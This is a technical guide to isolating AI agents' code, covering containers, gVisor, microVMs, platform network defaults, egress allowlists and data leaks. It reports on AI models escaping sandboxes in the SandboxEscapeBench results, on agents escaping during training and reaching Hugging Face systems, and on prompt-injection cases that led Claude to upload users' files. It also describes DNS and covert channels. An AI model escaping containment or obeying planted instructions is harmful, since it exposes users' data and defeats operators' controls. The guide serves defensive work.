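Disk speed was Firecracker's weakest result in 2020. It completed about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, because it handled them one at a time. This limit would slow down a database serving many users at once. It would hardly affect a script that reads one sales file, since a single small read took only 49 microseconds longer than on the bare machine. Amazon's engineers expected to remove the bottleneck, so the 13,000 figure may no longer apply.

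### Side channels

Even if the software has no flaws, workloads on the same machine still share its hardware. A side channel lets one program infer another's data from effects on that hardware, such as how quickly the processor reads from memory. The attacker never opens the other tenant's file, so the checks described above don't apply.

Containers have extra channels of this kind because they share a kernel. The kernel's file cache can reveal which files another workload has read, and its status pages have leaked information in the past. A microVM removes most of these channels but still shares the processor and memory chips with other workloads.

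Agache and colleagues therefore treat protection against side channels as a separate job for the host's operator. They recommend turning off simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share one processor core at once. They also advise operators not to merge identical pages of memory or share files between microVMs, to turn on the kernel's defences against known processor flaws, and to choose memory hardware that resists tampering. Amazon applies all of this in Lambda. Some of these measures reduce speed, and Firecracker doesn't address leaks through power use or temperature.

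Two cooperating programs can also use shared hardware as a covert channel, passing messages that no network rule would catch. Abdollahi and colleagues designed Airlock for agents that might try this. It puts the agent in one hardware-protected virtual machine and the software that enforces its rules in another, so an agent that takes over its own kernel still can't change the rules or the logs. On a development board, tasks took 7% longer on average, 91.4 seconds instead of 85.7. Abdollahi and colleagues acknowledge that timing and competition for shared resources could still carry information. A tenant who can't accept that risk needs a separate machine.

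### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether AI models can escape from containers. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes 18 scenarios. Four involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the software and settings used to run a single container, and six involve the kernel.

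The researchers placed each container inside a virtual machine, so that a model that escaped the container would still be isolated from their systems. They hid a short text on the virtual machine, outside the container, and counted an attempt as successful only if the model retrieved it. The models had a command line and, in most scenarios, administrator rights inside the container. The researchers told the models to escape but did not reveal which weakness they had planted. Nobody monitored or interrupted the models.

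An expert rated each scenario from 1 to 5 by how long it would take a security professional, and two others checked the ratings. Each model made five attempts per scenario, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At levels 1 and 2, which should take a professional less than half an hour, the large models had high success rates. Most of these scenarios involved common configuration mistakes. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts. No model succeeded at levels 4 or 5.

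Each doubling of the token budget raised the overall success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, although the increase was less regular in individual scenarios. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker can afford to repeat them. A model that solves a scenario once in five tries on average has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries.

Some low scores may reflect refusals as well as lack of skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of attempts, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. But in 92% of its failures, GPT-5.2 stopped before using its whole budget, and it often cited a lack of authorisation. Such refusals don't reliably protect a weak container, because a model that refuses in one situation may continue in another.

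These results were soon out of date. In March, Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reported that no model had solved the kernel-level scenarios. Within two months, Marchand and colleagues had tested several newer models with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved every scenario at least once.

The update lists a 56% success rate for Opus 4.5 for comparison, but the original results put it at 49%. The two figures may measure different things, since solving 10 of the 18 scenarios at least once would give 56%.

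Mythos Preview failed on 14 attempts. If it made five attempts at each scenario, as the earlier models did, it succeeded in 76 of 90, or 84%. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each succeeded in about two-thirds of their attempts. Part of the improvement over the older models may come from a budget forty times larger.

All 14 of Mythos Preview's failures ended when it crashed its own sandbox. In a real deployment, a crash would end the attempt and might alert the operator, but an operator who automatically restarts crashed sandboxes without investigating would give the agent another try.

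The benchmark shows that a capable model can escape from a container with a known weakness. The researchers put such a weakness in every scenario so that each one had a solution. The results therefore don't measure how often real containers have these weaknesses, or how likely a model is to escape from a correctly configured, up-to-date one. The benchmark also doesn't test microVMs, because escapes from the surrounding virtual machine and hardware side channels were outside its scope.

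Adding a stronger boundary, such as a virtual machine, also adds settings that somebody can get wrong. During development, models found four unintended ways to reach the hidden text, and two of them relied on a configuration mistake in the virtual machine, not in the container. The researchers corrected these mistakes before the final tests.

Abdollahi and colleagues cite two reports from 2026 as evidence on better-configured sandboxes. The security company Trail of Bits describes agents that escaped from virtual machines, and OpenAI describes agents that escaped different kinds of sandbox during training. From these reports, Abdollahi and colleagues argue that none of containers, gVisor or microVMs is sufficient against capable agents. The cases show that stronger boundaries can fail, but they don't provide a failure rate to compare with the results for containers.

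### Shared kernels or bad settings

Critics of containers argue that good settings can't compensate for a shared kernel. Podala Narasimha says one kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape, and so wants generated code to run in gVisor or Kata. Marchand and colleagues cite advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which treats a virtual machine as the minimum and recommends a container inside it to remove more privileges. They add that developers should regard plain Docker as insufficient by default.

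The opposing view is that configuration and network access cause more trouble in practice. The benchmark partly supports this, because the models' easiest successes came from settings that an administrator could have corrected. The sales file also supports it, because a planted instruction could lead the agent to send the file to a stranger without escaping the sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) separates the boundary that protects the host from the one that controls what data can leave over the network.

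In a survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. The survey had only 68 such users, and Prasakis found them largely through personal and university contacts, so the percentage is only a rough indication. For someone who uses no sandbox, a well-configured container would be a large improvement, and replacing it with a microVM would add less.

The choice of boundary depends on whose data is on the machine. A company that rents a whole server to run one agent has few other workloads to protect. Its main risks come from the folders, keys and connections it gives the agent, so it should fix those first. The shared kernel is a more serious problem for a provider with hundreds of tenants on one server, because a single kernel flaw can compromise all of them even if every container is configured perfectly.

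The risk of bad settings is another reason to use a virtual machine. If a dangerous setting lets the agent break out of a container, the agent still has to break out of the virtual machine around it. But an agent that holds a powerful key to the company's Kubernetes system can use it over the network from inside any sandbox, including a virtual machine.

Amazon used such layers before it had Firecracker: Lambda originally gave each customer a virtual machine and used containers to separate that customer's functions inside it. Google Cloud's *Code execution in Cloud Run* describes a similar arrangement for agents, in which a sandbox starts inside an already isolated service. By default, the inner sandbox has no network access and doesn't receive the outer container's environment variables or secrets. However, it can read the outer container's files, so the agent could still read a key saved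 in one of them.

### Matching the boundary to the threat

"Own code" in the table below means programs a team wrote, or code a model wrote from the team's own instructions and data, using packages the team has checked. The main danger with such code is a mistake, and mistakes don't normally exploit kernel flaws.

The analyst's job falls under untrusted input, because the sales file contains comments that strangers wrote. Here the choice between gVisor and a microVM is mostly practical. gVisor suits rented machines that don't support KVM, and agents that spend most of their time waiting for the model. A microVM is better for work that opens many files or depends on unusual Linux features.

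For many tenants, the table's recommendation is a microVM, in line with Wang and Zheng and the British guidance. A plain container isn't enough in this case. According to Marchand and colleagues, large providers typically use either microVMs or gVisor, so gVisor could also be an option for a provider with the staff to maintain it.

| Threat | Suitable boundary | Settings that also matter | What remains possible |
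|---|---|---|---|
| Own code | Sandlock or a hardened container | Make only the project folder available; limit memory and running time | Damage to the files in that folder; escape through a kernel flaw |
| Untrusted input, one organisation | gVisor or a microVM, with hardened container settings inside | Share no sensitive host folders or control interfaces; use a new sandbox for each job; restrict egress | Leaks through permitted connections; escape through flaws in the isolation software |
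| Many tenants who may attack each other | A separate microVM for each tenant, never reused for another | Turn on side-channel protections; patch hosts quickly; give the most sensitive tenants their own machines | Escape through flaws in KVM or the microVM software; leaks through shared hardware |

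## Comparing what the hosted platforms promise

The provider of a hosted agent, not the customer, chooses its isolation boundary. Customers have to judge that choice largely from what the provider publishes, and providers often don't name the isolation technology they use. They are more specific about a new sandbox's default settings, which differ sharply between services.

Google runs two of the four services in the table below. The Gemini API is its general interface for developers, and Agent Platform is a part of Google Cloud aimed at businesses. The entries come mainly from Google's *Environments in managed agents*, Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform sandbox environment*, Anthropic's *Cloud sandbox reference* and *Cloud environment setup*, and OpenAI's shell guide. Agent Platform's release status comes from a launch guide by Digital Applied (2026). Each date is a day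 in 2026 when the source contained that entry.

| | Gemini API | Agent Platform | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI hosted shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed isolation technology | None; Google writes "sandbox" and "container" (Oct 30) | None; Google Cloud writes "execution container" (May 23) | "Isolated Linux containers", with no further detail (Nov 24) | "Containers", with no further detail (May 30) |
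| Default network access | Unrestricted (Oct 30) | None (June 24) | Unrestricted for environments created through the API; limited for sandboxes created through Claude Studio (Nov 24) | None (May 30) |
| CPU and memory | 4 cores, 16 GB (Oct 30) | No figures (May 23) | Up to 8 GB; no CPU figure (Nov 24) | The customer can set a memory limit, 1 GB in OpenAI's example; no CPU figure (May 30) |
| Sharing between sessions | Requests with the same environment ID share files and packages (Oct 30) | Agents with the same environment ID share one environment (May 23) | Each session gets a new sandbox and shares no files (Nov 24) | Requests that name the same container share its files (May 30) |
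| Retention | Sandbox stops after 15 idle minutes; Google deletes it 7 days after its last activity (Oct 30) | 7 days, restarted by each interaction (May 23) | Transcripts remain until the customer deletes them (Nov 24) | OpenAI deletes the data when the container expires, after 20 idle minutes in its example (May 30) |
| Release status | Preview (Oct 30) | Beta version of the API, according to Digital Applied (May 19) | Beta (Nov 24) | No preview or beta label (May 30) |

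OpenAI's entries predate its Agents API, released in September, so they may not apply to it. Google Cloud's entries are about as old, except the one on network access. Google Cloud states that the sandbox starts without external network access, but its feature list, higher up, has the line "Network isolation: Disabled by default", which could be misread to mean that the network is open.

The analyst's sales file would fit easily in any of these sandboxes. A job that needs 12 GB of memory would fit in the Gemini API's sandbox but not in Anthropic's. Google describes its figures as a fixed allocation, whereas "up to 8 GB" is a maximum that a session isn't guaranteed to get.

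Google and Anthropic use the word "environment" for different things, which affects whether jobs share files. On Google's services, an environment is a particular sandbox with its files, and a developer who sends the same ID again gets those files back. On Anthropic's platform, an environment is a configuration from which each session gets its own new sandbox. If an accounting firm runs one agent for two retailers and uses a single environment ID for both, the second retailer's job on Anthropic's platform starts without the first retailer's files. On Google's services, both retailers' sales files would be in the same sandbox, and an instruction planted in one file could make the agent leak both.

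### Opposite network defaults

The analyst's agent in the earlier trace had to install a charting package. That installation fails under the defaults of Agent Platform or OpenAI's shell until somebody allows access to the package site. The defaults of the Gemini API and Anthropic's API allow the installation immediately, but they also allow a script to send the sales file to a stranger.

Google's Gemini API and Agent Platform both use its Antigravity software and accept similar requests, so a team could move an agent between them with few changes. If the team moves from the Gemini API to Agent Platform without specifying a network setting, downloads fail and somebody notices. Moving the other way without specifying one gives the agent network access and causes no error.

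The two services may differ because they serve different audiences. Google Cloud presents the closed network as part of its security for enterprises, while an open one lets a developer's first experiment work without configuration. The two are easy to confuse. Digital Applied's May guide gave the addresses of both services but described the sandbox as having no outbound network access by default, which contradicts Google's October documentation for the Gemini API. Google may have changed the default in between, or the guide may have applied one service's rule to both. Either way, a Gemini API customer who still relied on the guide would wrongly assume that the sandbox was closed.

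Pluto Security, an outside security company, reported that Claude Managed Agents also starts with unrestricted network access. Anthropic confirms this for environments created through the API. Sandboxes created through Claude Studio instead start with limited access, which means they can reach outside hosts only if the customer lists those hosts or turns on other exceptions.

Anthropic advises customers to use limited mode unless the agent must reach sites they can't list in advance, although its API defaults to unrestricted mode. Its reasons are that, under the default permissions, the agent's shell commands run without anyone's approval, anything in the sandbox can leave it, and the agent may try another route after a site blocks it. Anthropic also warns that "model behavior is not a security control", so customers can't rely on the model's good conduct to make up for an open network. Unrestricted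 mode does have a general safety blocklist, but Anthropic says this doesn't limit which other sites the agent can reach.

In a separate review, Pluto Security called the default configuration "maximally permissive" and found no documentation devoted to security. By November, Anthropic had published its warnings about open networks and a page on security duties for customers who host their own sandboxes, so the second criticism no longer holds, but the default had not changed. The network controls worked in Pluto Security's tests once it had turned them on. It noted that the sandbox can still reach Anthropic's own infrastructure, so the customer's allowlist doesn't cover every destination the sandbox can reach.

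On OpenAI's platform, opening the network takes two decisions. An administrator lists the domains the organisation permits, and a developer then asks for some of them in a particular request. The request fails if it includes a domain that isn't on the list. A developer therefore can't open the network alone unless they are also an administrator.

The simplest precaution is to state the network setting in every configuration, even when it matches the current default. A change to the default or a move to another platform is then less likely to alter the agent's access unnoticed. Google lets customers retrieve an environment's network rules to check them. Anthropic doesn't keep old versions of an environment's configuration, so customers who often change it need a separate record of which settings each session had.

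### Boundaries the providers don't name

None of the four services says whether it uses a plain container, gVisor or a microVM. Digital Applied noticed the same omission in Google's material at launch and told readers not to assume any particular technology.

A service that says it uses "containers" may isolate code with more than a plain container. Cloudflare's *Set up Claude Managed Agents* describes a way to run an agent's sandbox on Cloudflare's servers. The option with stronger isolation runs each sandbox in a microVM, yet the product behind it is called Containers. "Isolated Linux containers" could likewise mean plain containers or containers with another barrier around them. The SandboxEscapeBench researchers reported that large providers typically use microVMs or gVisor, which makes a plain container less likely but doesn't establish what any one service uses.

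Google allows up to about five seconds for a new environment, while every technology in the earlier comparison starts in a fraction of a second. Most of the wait must come from other work, such as preparing files, so we can't tell from startup time which technology Google uses either.

A provider may have good reasons not to name its isolation technology, such as being free to change it without breaking a promise. The omission matters little to the analyst, who is most likely to lose data through permitted connections, but far more to a customer whose data would be worth an attack by another tenant. Such a customer can ask the provider to name the technology in writing, or rent a sandbox from a company that already does.

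### Mechanisms, properties and commitments

Providers make three kinds of statement about their sandboxes, and the difference affects how much weight a customer can put on them.

A documented mechanism is one described in enough detail for a customer to test. For example, when a sandbox in Anthropic's limited mode makes a web request to a host that isn't allowed, it receives a 403 error containing the blocked host's name. A customer can check this by requesting an unlisted site, and can just as easily check that OpenAI rejects domains outside the organisation's list.

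Words such as "isolated" and "secure" describe a property without explaining how the provider achieves it. Google Cloud calls its sandbox a "secure, fully managed execution container". That may well be true, but no single test could confirm or refute it because the phrase doesn't specify which attackers the sandbox can withstand. Anthropic similarly lists "multitenant isolation" among its own duties without explaining what separates the tenants.

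If a provider breaks a contractual commitment, the customer may have a legal claim. The clearest example in Anthropic's *API and data retention* is the agreement for customers that handle American health records. Anthropic relies on the signed agreement to determine which features are covered, and applies the exact version that each customer downloaded. Providers can change their documentation much more easily. Anthropic reserves the right to alter its list of permitted package sites, and Google warns that the features of its preview may change.

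A description of the mechanism can also correct a label that suggests too much protection. On Anthropic's platform, a memory store is a set of notes that agents can use across sessions, and a customer can attach one as read-only. In a self-hosted sandbox, according to Anthropic's *Security model*, this setting prevents changes from reaching the stored original. But the agent's shell commands can still alter the copy in the sandbox, and later steps of the same session may read the altered notes. A customer who saw only the words "read-only" would probably expect the copy to be protected too.

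### Self-hosted sandboxes for Claude

Anthropic introduced self-hosted sandboxes in May 2026. According to Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes*, when the customer's application starts a session, Anthropic puts the session in a queue. A worker, which is a program on the customer's side, claims the session and downloads the agent's memory stores and skills (reusable instructions and scripts). The worker then runs each command the model proposes and sends back the result. It makes only outgoing connections, so the customer doesn't have to open its network to outside traffic. If no worker is running, the session waits in the queue.

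At launch, Anthropic promised that files and repositories wouldn't leave the customer's perimeter. The files do stay there, but whatever the agent's commands print goes to the model and into the session transcript, which Anthropic stores until the customer deletes it. Skills and the original memory stores also remain with Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic adds self-hosted sandboxes and MCP tunnels to Claude Managed Agents* observed that Anthropic wasn't handing over full control of the agent.

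Anthropic's web search and web fetch tools also keep running on its own servers. A self-hosted environment doesn't limit which sites they reach, and the retailer's firewall can't either, because the traffic never passes through it. The retailer has to restrict these tools in the agent's settings. Otherwise, an agent in a tightly closed sandbox could still read a web page that contains planted instructions.

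Self-hosting is also less convenient. Anthropic rejects sessions that attach files or code repositories to a self-hosted environment, so the analyst could no longer attach `orders.csv` through its API. The retailer's staff would have to place the file in the sandbox themselves.

Self-hosting can also weaken isolation. In Anthropic's introductory example, the customer starts the worker directly on a Linux or macOS computer, and the model's commands run there with the worker's permissions. If the retailer followed this example on an ordinary office server without adding isolation, its agent would run as an unconfined process on that server instead of in a container on Anthropic's machines. Anthropic publishes separate instructions for starting sandboxes on Kubernetes and other systems, and the retailer would need a similar sandbox before the agent read buyers' comments.

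Anthropic says it doesn't inspect the customer's sandbox image, the software package the sandbox starts from, so it can't detect malicious code there. It advises customers to harden the sandbox with container settings like those in the previous section. The customer also has to keep each agent's tools separate, restrict outgoing traffic and protect the key that connects the worker to the queue. Anthropic can spot unusual use of that key but can't know that somebody has stolen it. Once the customer revokes a stolen key, the worker's next request with it fails.

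A customer that doesn't want to build a sandbox can rent one. Anthropic named Cloudflare, Daytona, Modal and Vercel at launch, and by November 29 it listed guides from eleven services, including AWS Lambda MicroVMs. Some of these services disclose more about their boundaries than the model companies do. Cloudflare offers a choice between a microVM and an isolate, a lighter compartment within a shared program. Isolates start in milliseconds and cost much less, but a job that needs a Linux command line and arbitrary programs should run in a microVM. Anthropic's announcement describes Vercel's sandboxes as having "VM security" and Modal's as using a custom container runtime, but these descriptions are too vague to compare with the options in the previous section.

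Renting a sandbox adds a third company to the arrangement. With Cloudflare, Anthropic runs the loop and Cloudflare runs the machines. The software connecting them is a template that the customer copies into its own Cloudflare account and can modify. It gives each session its own sandbox and applies the rules for outgoing traffic, so a careless change by the customer could weaken the restrictions even if neither Anthropic nor Cloudflare made a mistake.

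VentureBeat reported around the launch that other approaches, including OpenAI's, didn't separate the loop from tool execution in this way. OpenAI already let developers run shell commands on their own machines, but developers had to relay each command and result themselves. OpenAI's Agents API has since narrowed the gap by offering self-hosted sandboxes too.

### Who is responsible for what

The table below shows the division for each of the three arrangements Anthropic now offers. The last column describes the private beta it opened in November, in which the customer hosts everything except the model.

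| Task | Anthropic hosts the sandbox | Customer hosts the sandbox | Customer hosts the whole service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the loop | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
| Storing session transcripts | Anthropic, until the customer deletes them | Anthropic, until the customer deletes them; the customer also handles any copies on its side | Customer |
| Building and securing the sandbox | Anthropic | Customer, or the company it rents from | Customer |
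| Keeping sessions apart | Anthropic | Anthropic for the queue; the customer or its provider for the sandboxes | Customer |
| Limiting outgoing traffic | Customer sets the rules and Anthropic enforces them | Customer, except for web tools on Anthropic's servers | Customer |
| Deciding which data and credentials the agent gets | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Checking what the agent did | Customer | Customer | Customer |

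The last two rows are the same in every column, so the retailer keeps much of the risk to its sales file whichever arrangement it buys.

The other providers divide the work similarly. According to Google Cloud's *Managed Agents API on Agent Platform overview*, the sandbox starts without access to external systems or credentials, and the developer is responsible for any connection added later. Google Cloud also expects the developer to limit the credentials, test new tools on sample data and monitor the agent once it has network access. OpenAI asks customers to review the commands and their output, and to record which hosts the agent asked for and which it actually contacted. OpenAI's data controls cover only its own systems. If the agent sends exchange-rate requests to an outside website, that website's policies apply to their contents.

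### Contracts and audits

Anthropic offers two arrangements for sensitive data. Under zero data retention, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the response. The other covers health records protected by HIPAA, an American privacy law, and requires a signed agreement. Claude Managed Agents isn't eligible for either, because it keeps transcripts and other records so that a session can pause and resume.

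Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview* explicitly applies both exclusions to self-hosted sandboxes too. Only a customer that hosts the whole service can have zero data retention, since it stores the transcripts itself, and even then health records aren't covered. The names "self-hosted sandboxes" and "self-hosted Claude Managed Agents" are so similar that a buyer could easily choose the one that doesn't meet its legal needs.

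If an organisation set up for health records requests an excluded feature, Anthropic's API generally rejects the request with an error. The API does not block such requests from an organisation with zero data retention, so its staff could start an agent session assuming that Anthropic would store nothing, and the transcript would remain until somebody deleted it.

Data retention also depends on the model. Anthropic keeps data from several of its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for 30 days and doesn't offer them with zero data retention unless it gives express permission. With or without zero data retention, it may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag a session.

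These arrangements govern how Anthropic stores and protects data. They don't specify how strongly it separates one tenant's code from another's, so a hospital couldn't tell from a signed agreement on health records alone what kind of sandbox it was renting.

An audit report or certificate applies only to the services and dates in its scope, so a certificate for a provider's main API might not cover an agent service still in beta. Similarly, Anthropic's health-data agreement generally excludes beta features. Customers should ask for the scope statement and check whether it names the agent service and its sandboxes. They should also find out what the auditors tested, because an audit of how staff handle passwords provides little evidence about whether code can escape the sandbox.

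For a self-hosted sandbox, even a thorough audit of Anthropic would not cover the customer's worker, image or firewall, which Anthropic does not inspect. The customer would need evidence from the sandbox company for the parts it rents and its own audit of the rest.

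## Setting network access and allowing packages

The customer chooses which sites the agent's code may contact, whichever company runs the sandbox. Hosted platforms usually enforce this with an egress proxy, a server outside the sandbox that relays its outgoing traffic.

### How an egress proxy decides

Suppose the analyst's script requests exchange rates from `rates.example`. The decision takes four steps:

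1. The script connects to the proxy and gives the name of the site it wants.
2. The proxy compares the name with the entries on the allowlist.
3. If no entry matches, the proxy returns a 403 error and logs the refusal.
4. If an entry matches, the proxy connects to the site and passes data in both directions.

*Tool Execution Sandbox*, the documentation for a small software project called Agent Assembly, specifies that the proxy refuses a request to an unlisted site before opening any outside connection, so nothing reaches the site. Agent Assembly treats an empty allowlist as no filter, whereas an empty list in Anthropic's limited mode blocks every host. A customer who moves a configuration between products should therefore check what an empty list does.

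Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy can normally see which host a program requests but not which page, which account or what data. Some proxies decrypt the traffic to inspect it. Pluto Security found that Claude Managed Agents does this, although Anthropic's documented rules cover only the host's name. In the same tests, Pluto Security identified the sandbox's isolation layer as gVisor, which Anthropic's documentation doesn't name.

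A proxy can control all of a sandbox's traffic only if the network blocks every other route out. Programs usually find the proxy through settings inside the sandbox, and a hostile script can ignore those settings. When Pluto Security removed the proxy settings from a Claude sandbox, direct connections timed out and arbitrary site names didn't resolve. The proxy also checked a signed token on every request. OpenAI similarly sends all outbound requests from its hosted containers through one policy layer, which Xu and colleagues say also keeps the traffic observable.

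Some proxies apply narrower rules. NVIDIA's OpenShell allows a connection only if both the destination and the program making it match the same rule. The rules can then let the Python installer reach the package registry but not GitHub, and let GitHub's command-line tool reach GitHub but not the registry. This would stop a simple script from sending the sales file to GitHub, but an instruction could still get the agent to send it with the permitted tool.

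### None, allowlist or unrestricted

Without network access, the analyst's agent can still read the sales file, calculate totals and write a report. Google's sandbox comes with pandas and numpy, two Python packages for working with data, so the agent can add up revenue without downloading anything. But Google doesn't list a charting package among the preinstalled software, and the agent couldn't fetch exchange rates. On Anthropic's platform, attached files and GitHub repositories stay available even when the allowlist is empty, so an agent that only reads existing code may not need a network connection.

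When a sandbox blocks network access, an allowlist restores connections to hosts named in advance. To draw one up, a team can run the agent on harmless data and read the log. Docker's sandboxes, for example, record which hosts an agent tried to reach, which rule applied and how often. The agent may have tried to reach more hosts than the job requires, so someone still has to justify each entry on the allowlist.

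An allowlist blocks any site nobody listed, including ones the agent needs. NVIDIA's team recommends approving such connections individually, which works for a developer at a keyboard, but an agent running overnight would have to wait until morning. The team also suggests a company-wide blocklist that individual users can't override.

Unrestricted access suits research where the sites needed can't be predicted. Anthropic warns that the agent can then submit forms, create accounts and change data on other people's sites, and that on some sites even fetching a page changes something. It advises customers who use this mode to keep secrets and sensitive files out of the sandbox and to consider requiring approval for shell commands. The analyst can't follow the first recommendation because the job uses a sensitive sales file.

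Claude Code, another Anthropic product, uses the middle setting by default in its cloud sessions. Anthropic says that at this level, called "Trusted", sessions can use their network to reach only package registries and other listed domains.

### An allowlist for GitHub and PyPI

Suppose a developer wants an agent to copy a project from GitHub, install packages from PyPI, the main public registry for Python, and run the project's tests. OpenAI uses a similar job as an example and lists three hosts. In Google's format, the same allowlist looks like this:

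```
"network": {
  "allowlist": [
    {"domain": "github.com"},
    {"domain": "pypi.org"},
    {"domain": "files.pythonhosted.org"}
  ]
}
```

PyPI needs two allowlist entries because `pypi.org` provides the index and `files.pythonhosted.org` provides the packages. An example in Schmid's *Gemini Managed Agents* lists only the first. With that list, the installer would probably find a package in the index but fail to download it.

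The next table compares this allowlist with two variations. The last host stands for a server run by an attacker.

| Requested host | The three entries above | With `*` added | With `*.github.com` instead of `github.com` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `github.com` | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| `api.github.com` | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| `pypi.org` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| `files.pythonhosted.org` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
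| `raw.githubusercontent.com` | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| `stranger.example` | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

The `*` entry matches every host, so the second variation restricts nothing. Google includes it in many of its own examples because an allowlist entry can make the proxy add a credential to requests for a host, as well as permit them. In one example, the list contains GitHub's API with a token, then `pypi.org`, then `*`. The last entry lets the agent reach all other sites without the token, which makes the `pypi.org` entry redundant. A developer who copies the example restricts where the token is sent, but the agent can still send data to any host. Deleting the `*` entry limits the agent to GitHub's API and `pypi.org`.

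The wildcard `*.github.com` doesn't match the root domain `github.com`, because it matches only names that end in `.github.com`, including the leading dot. Google and Anthropic both require a separate entry for the root. On Anthropic's platform, an entry for `example.com` also doesn't cover `www.example.com`.

A wildcard that is too broad is harder to notice than a missing root domain because it doesn't make requests fail. In the Python version of Google's example for a private storage bucket, the proxy adds the customer's token to requests for `*.googleapis.com`, which covers every Google service under that domain. The JavaScript version is safer because it sends the token only to `storage.googleapis.com`. Both versions contain the `*` entry, so neither limits which sites the agent can reach.

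Anthropic's `allow_package_managers` setting allowed access to 36 hosts as of November 24, including registries for seven programming languages, Ubuntu's software archives, several container registries and the code hosts GitHub, GitLab and Bitbucket. A customer who needs only Python can leave the setting off, put the three hosts from the example in `allowed_hosts` and let the agent install packages as it works. Anthropic can also install a list of packages before the agent starts, but its API rejects the list unless `allow_package_managers` is on, even if the registry's hosts are already permitted.

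Even a correctly written allowlist has four weaknesses.

### Sites that accept uploads from anyone

An allowlist that permits a site usually permits every account on it. If the site accepts uploads, an injected instruction could make the agent send data to the attacker's account, and the proxy would allow it because it checks only whether the host is approved.

Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* demonstrated this weakness in Claude's code interpreter in October 2025. The interpreter's default network setting was "Package managers only", but its allowlist also included Anthropic's API, which can store files. A document with planted instructions led Claude to upload a user's private data to someone else's Anthropic account.

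Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, calling it a model safety problem. But on October 30, five days after the report, it confirmed that such data leaks are in scope. Its documentation already warned of the general risk and told users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. Embrace The Red proposed making the sandbox accept only connections that use the logged-in user's own account, so that no one would have to notice the upload in time to stop it.

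In January 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that the weakness was still open, this time in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for everyday office work, two days after its preview began. A blog entry with the same title by Willison (2026) confirms that Anthropic's API was again on the default allowlist. Neither account mentions Anthropic announcing a fix, so it isn't safe to assume that one exists.

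Claude Managed Agents is a separate product, and its published list of package hosts doesn't include Anthropic's API. But Pluto Security found that the product's limited mode adds six platform hosts to the customer's list, including a staging server and `sentry.io`, an error-monitoring service. Pluto Security thinks the platform needs some access of this kind to operate. A customer with sensitive data should ask Anthropic whether any of these hosts would accept data for another account.

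OpenAI tells customers to permit only domains that attackers can't use to receive stolen data. By that standard, the `github.com` entry in OpenAI's example is questionable, because anyone can open a GitHub account and upload files to it. If the agent only needs to read a project, the customer can copy the project into the sandbox beforehand and leave GitHub off the list. An agent that has to publish its changes needs some access to GitHub, so it is safer to keep customer data out of that sandbox.

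### Name lookups that stay open

Before a program can contact a site by name, it looks up the site's numeric address in the Domain Name System (DNS). DNS servers may forward the query to a server run by the domain's owner. A query can therefore carry a little information out of the sandbox, and the answer can carry some back in, even if the sandbox blocks all web traffic.

Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter runs agents' code in Firecracker microVMs, and Amazon advertised its Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter's 'Sandbox' mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that public DNS lookups still worked, and that BeyondTrust's researchers used them to send commands into a sandbox and get data out. The microVM's strong isolation didn't stop them because they didn't need to break it.

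BeyondTrust reported the problem on September 1, 2025. Amazon deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. Amazon said publicly that the service was operating as expected and that lookups had to work so that code could reach its S3 storage service. It pointed customers who wanted complete isolation to another mode, where they configure their own private network. But Amazon had also given the weakness a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the service was operating as expected.

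Amazon closed the channel on April 15, 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings. BeyondTrust reported the date in an update to its article, but older passages further down the page still describe the weakness as unfixed.

NVIDIA recommends limiting a sandbox to trusted DNS servers. This helps only if those servers refuse names that aren't on the allowlist, because a trusted server that forwards every query still lets information out. A simpler design gives the sandbox no DNS access and leaves lookups to the egress proxy, which performs them only for permitted sites.

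Pluto Security's results suggest that Claude Managed Agents works this way. The evidence for OpenAI's hosted shell is weaker. In *Responses API Outage* (2026), a developer reports that names didn't resolve outside the proxy, whether the network was restricted or disabled, but the service was malfunctioning during the test, so the result may not describe normal behaviour. Google's rules for its environments don't mention DNS, so a customer who relies on the `disabled` setting should test it.

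### Services with wider access than the sandbox

An attacker who takes over a permitted service, or makes it fetch other addresses, can use that service's connections from inside the sandbox. OpenAI gives a milder version of this warning, telling customers to be careful with intermediaries that forward requests to other services.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation got out of their sandbox through a package service they had permission to use, and went on to enter Hugging Face's internal systems. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) proposes four remedies:

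- Block the functions of the package service that an ordinary download never uses, such as its administration pages.
- Let the service connect only to the registries it serves.
- Monitor it for unusual activity, such as long connections, large outgoing transfers or repeated requests for packages that don't exist.
- Protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as if it were exposed to the internet.

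Restricting the service's own connections is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it limits the damage even if an attacker uses a flaw nobody knew about. Monitoring may detect an attack too late. GitLab reports that the agents needed about an hour to get out, so an alert that staff read the next day would not have stopped them.

These remedies apply to services the customer runs, such as an internal package server or a product database. The analyst's company can't change what PyPI or GitHub connects to, so for public services it can only keep the list short and remove entries when a job no longer needs them.

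### Search tools outside the sandbox's rules

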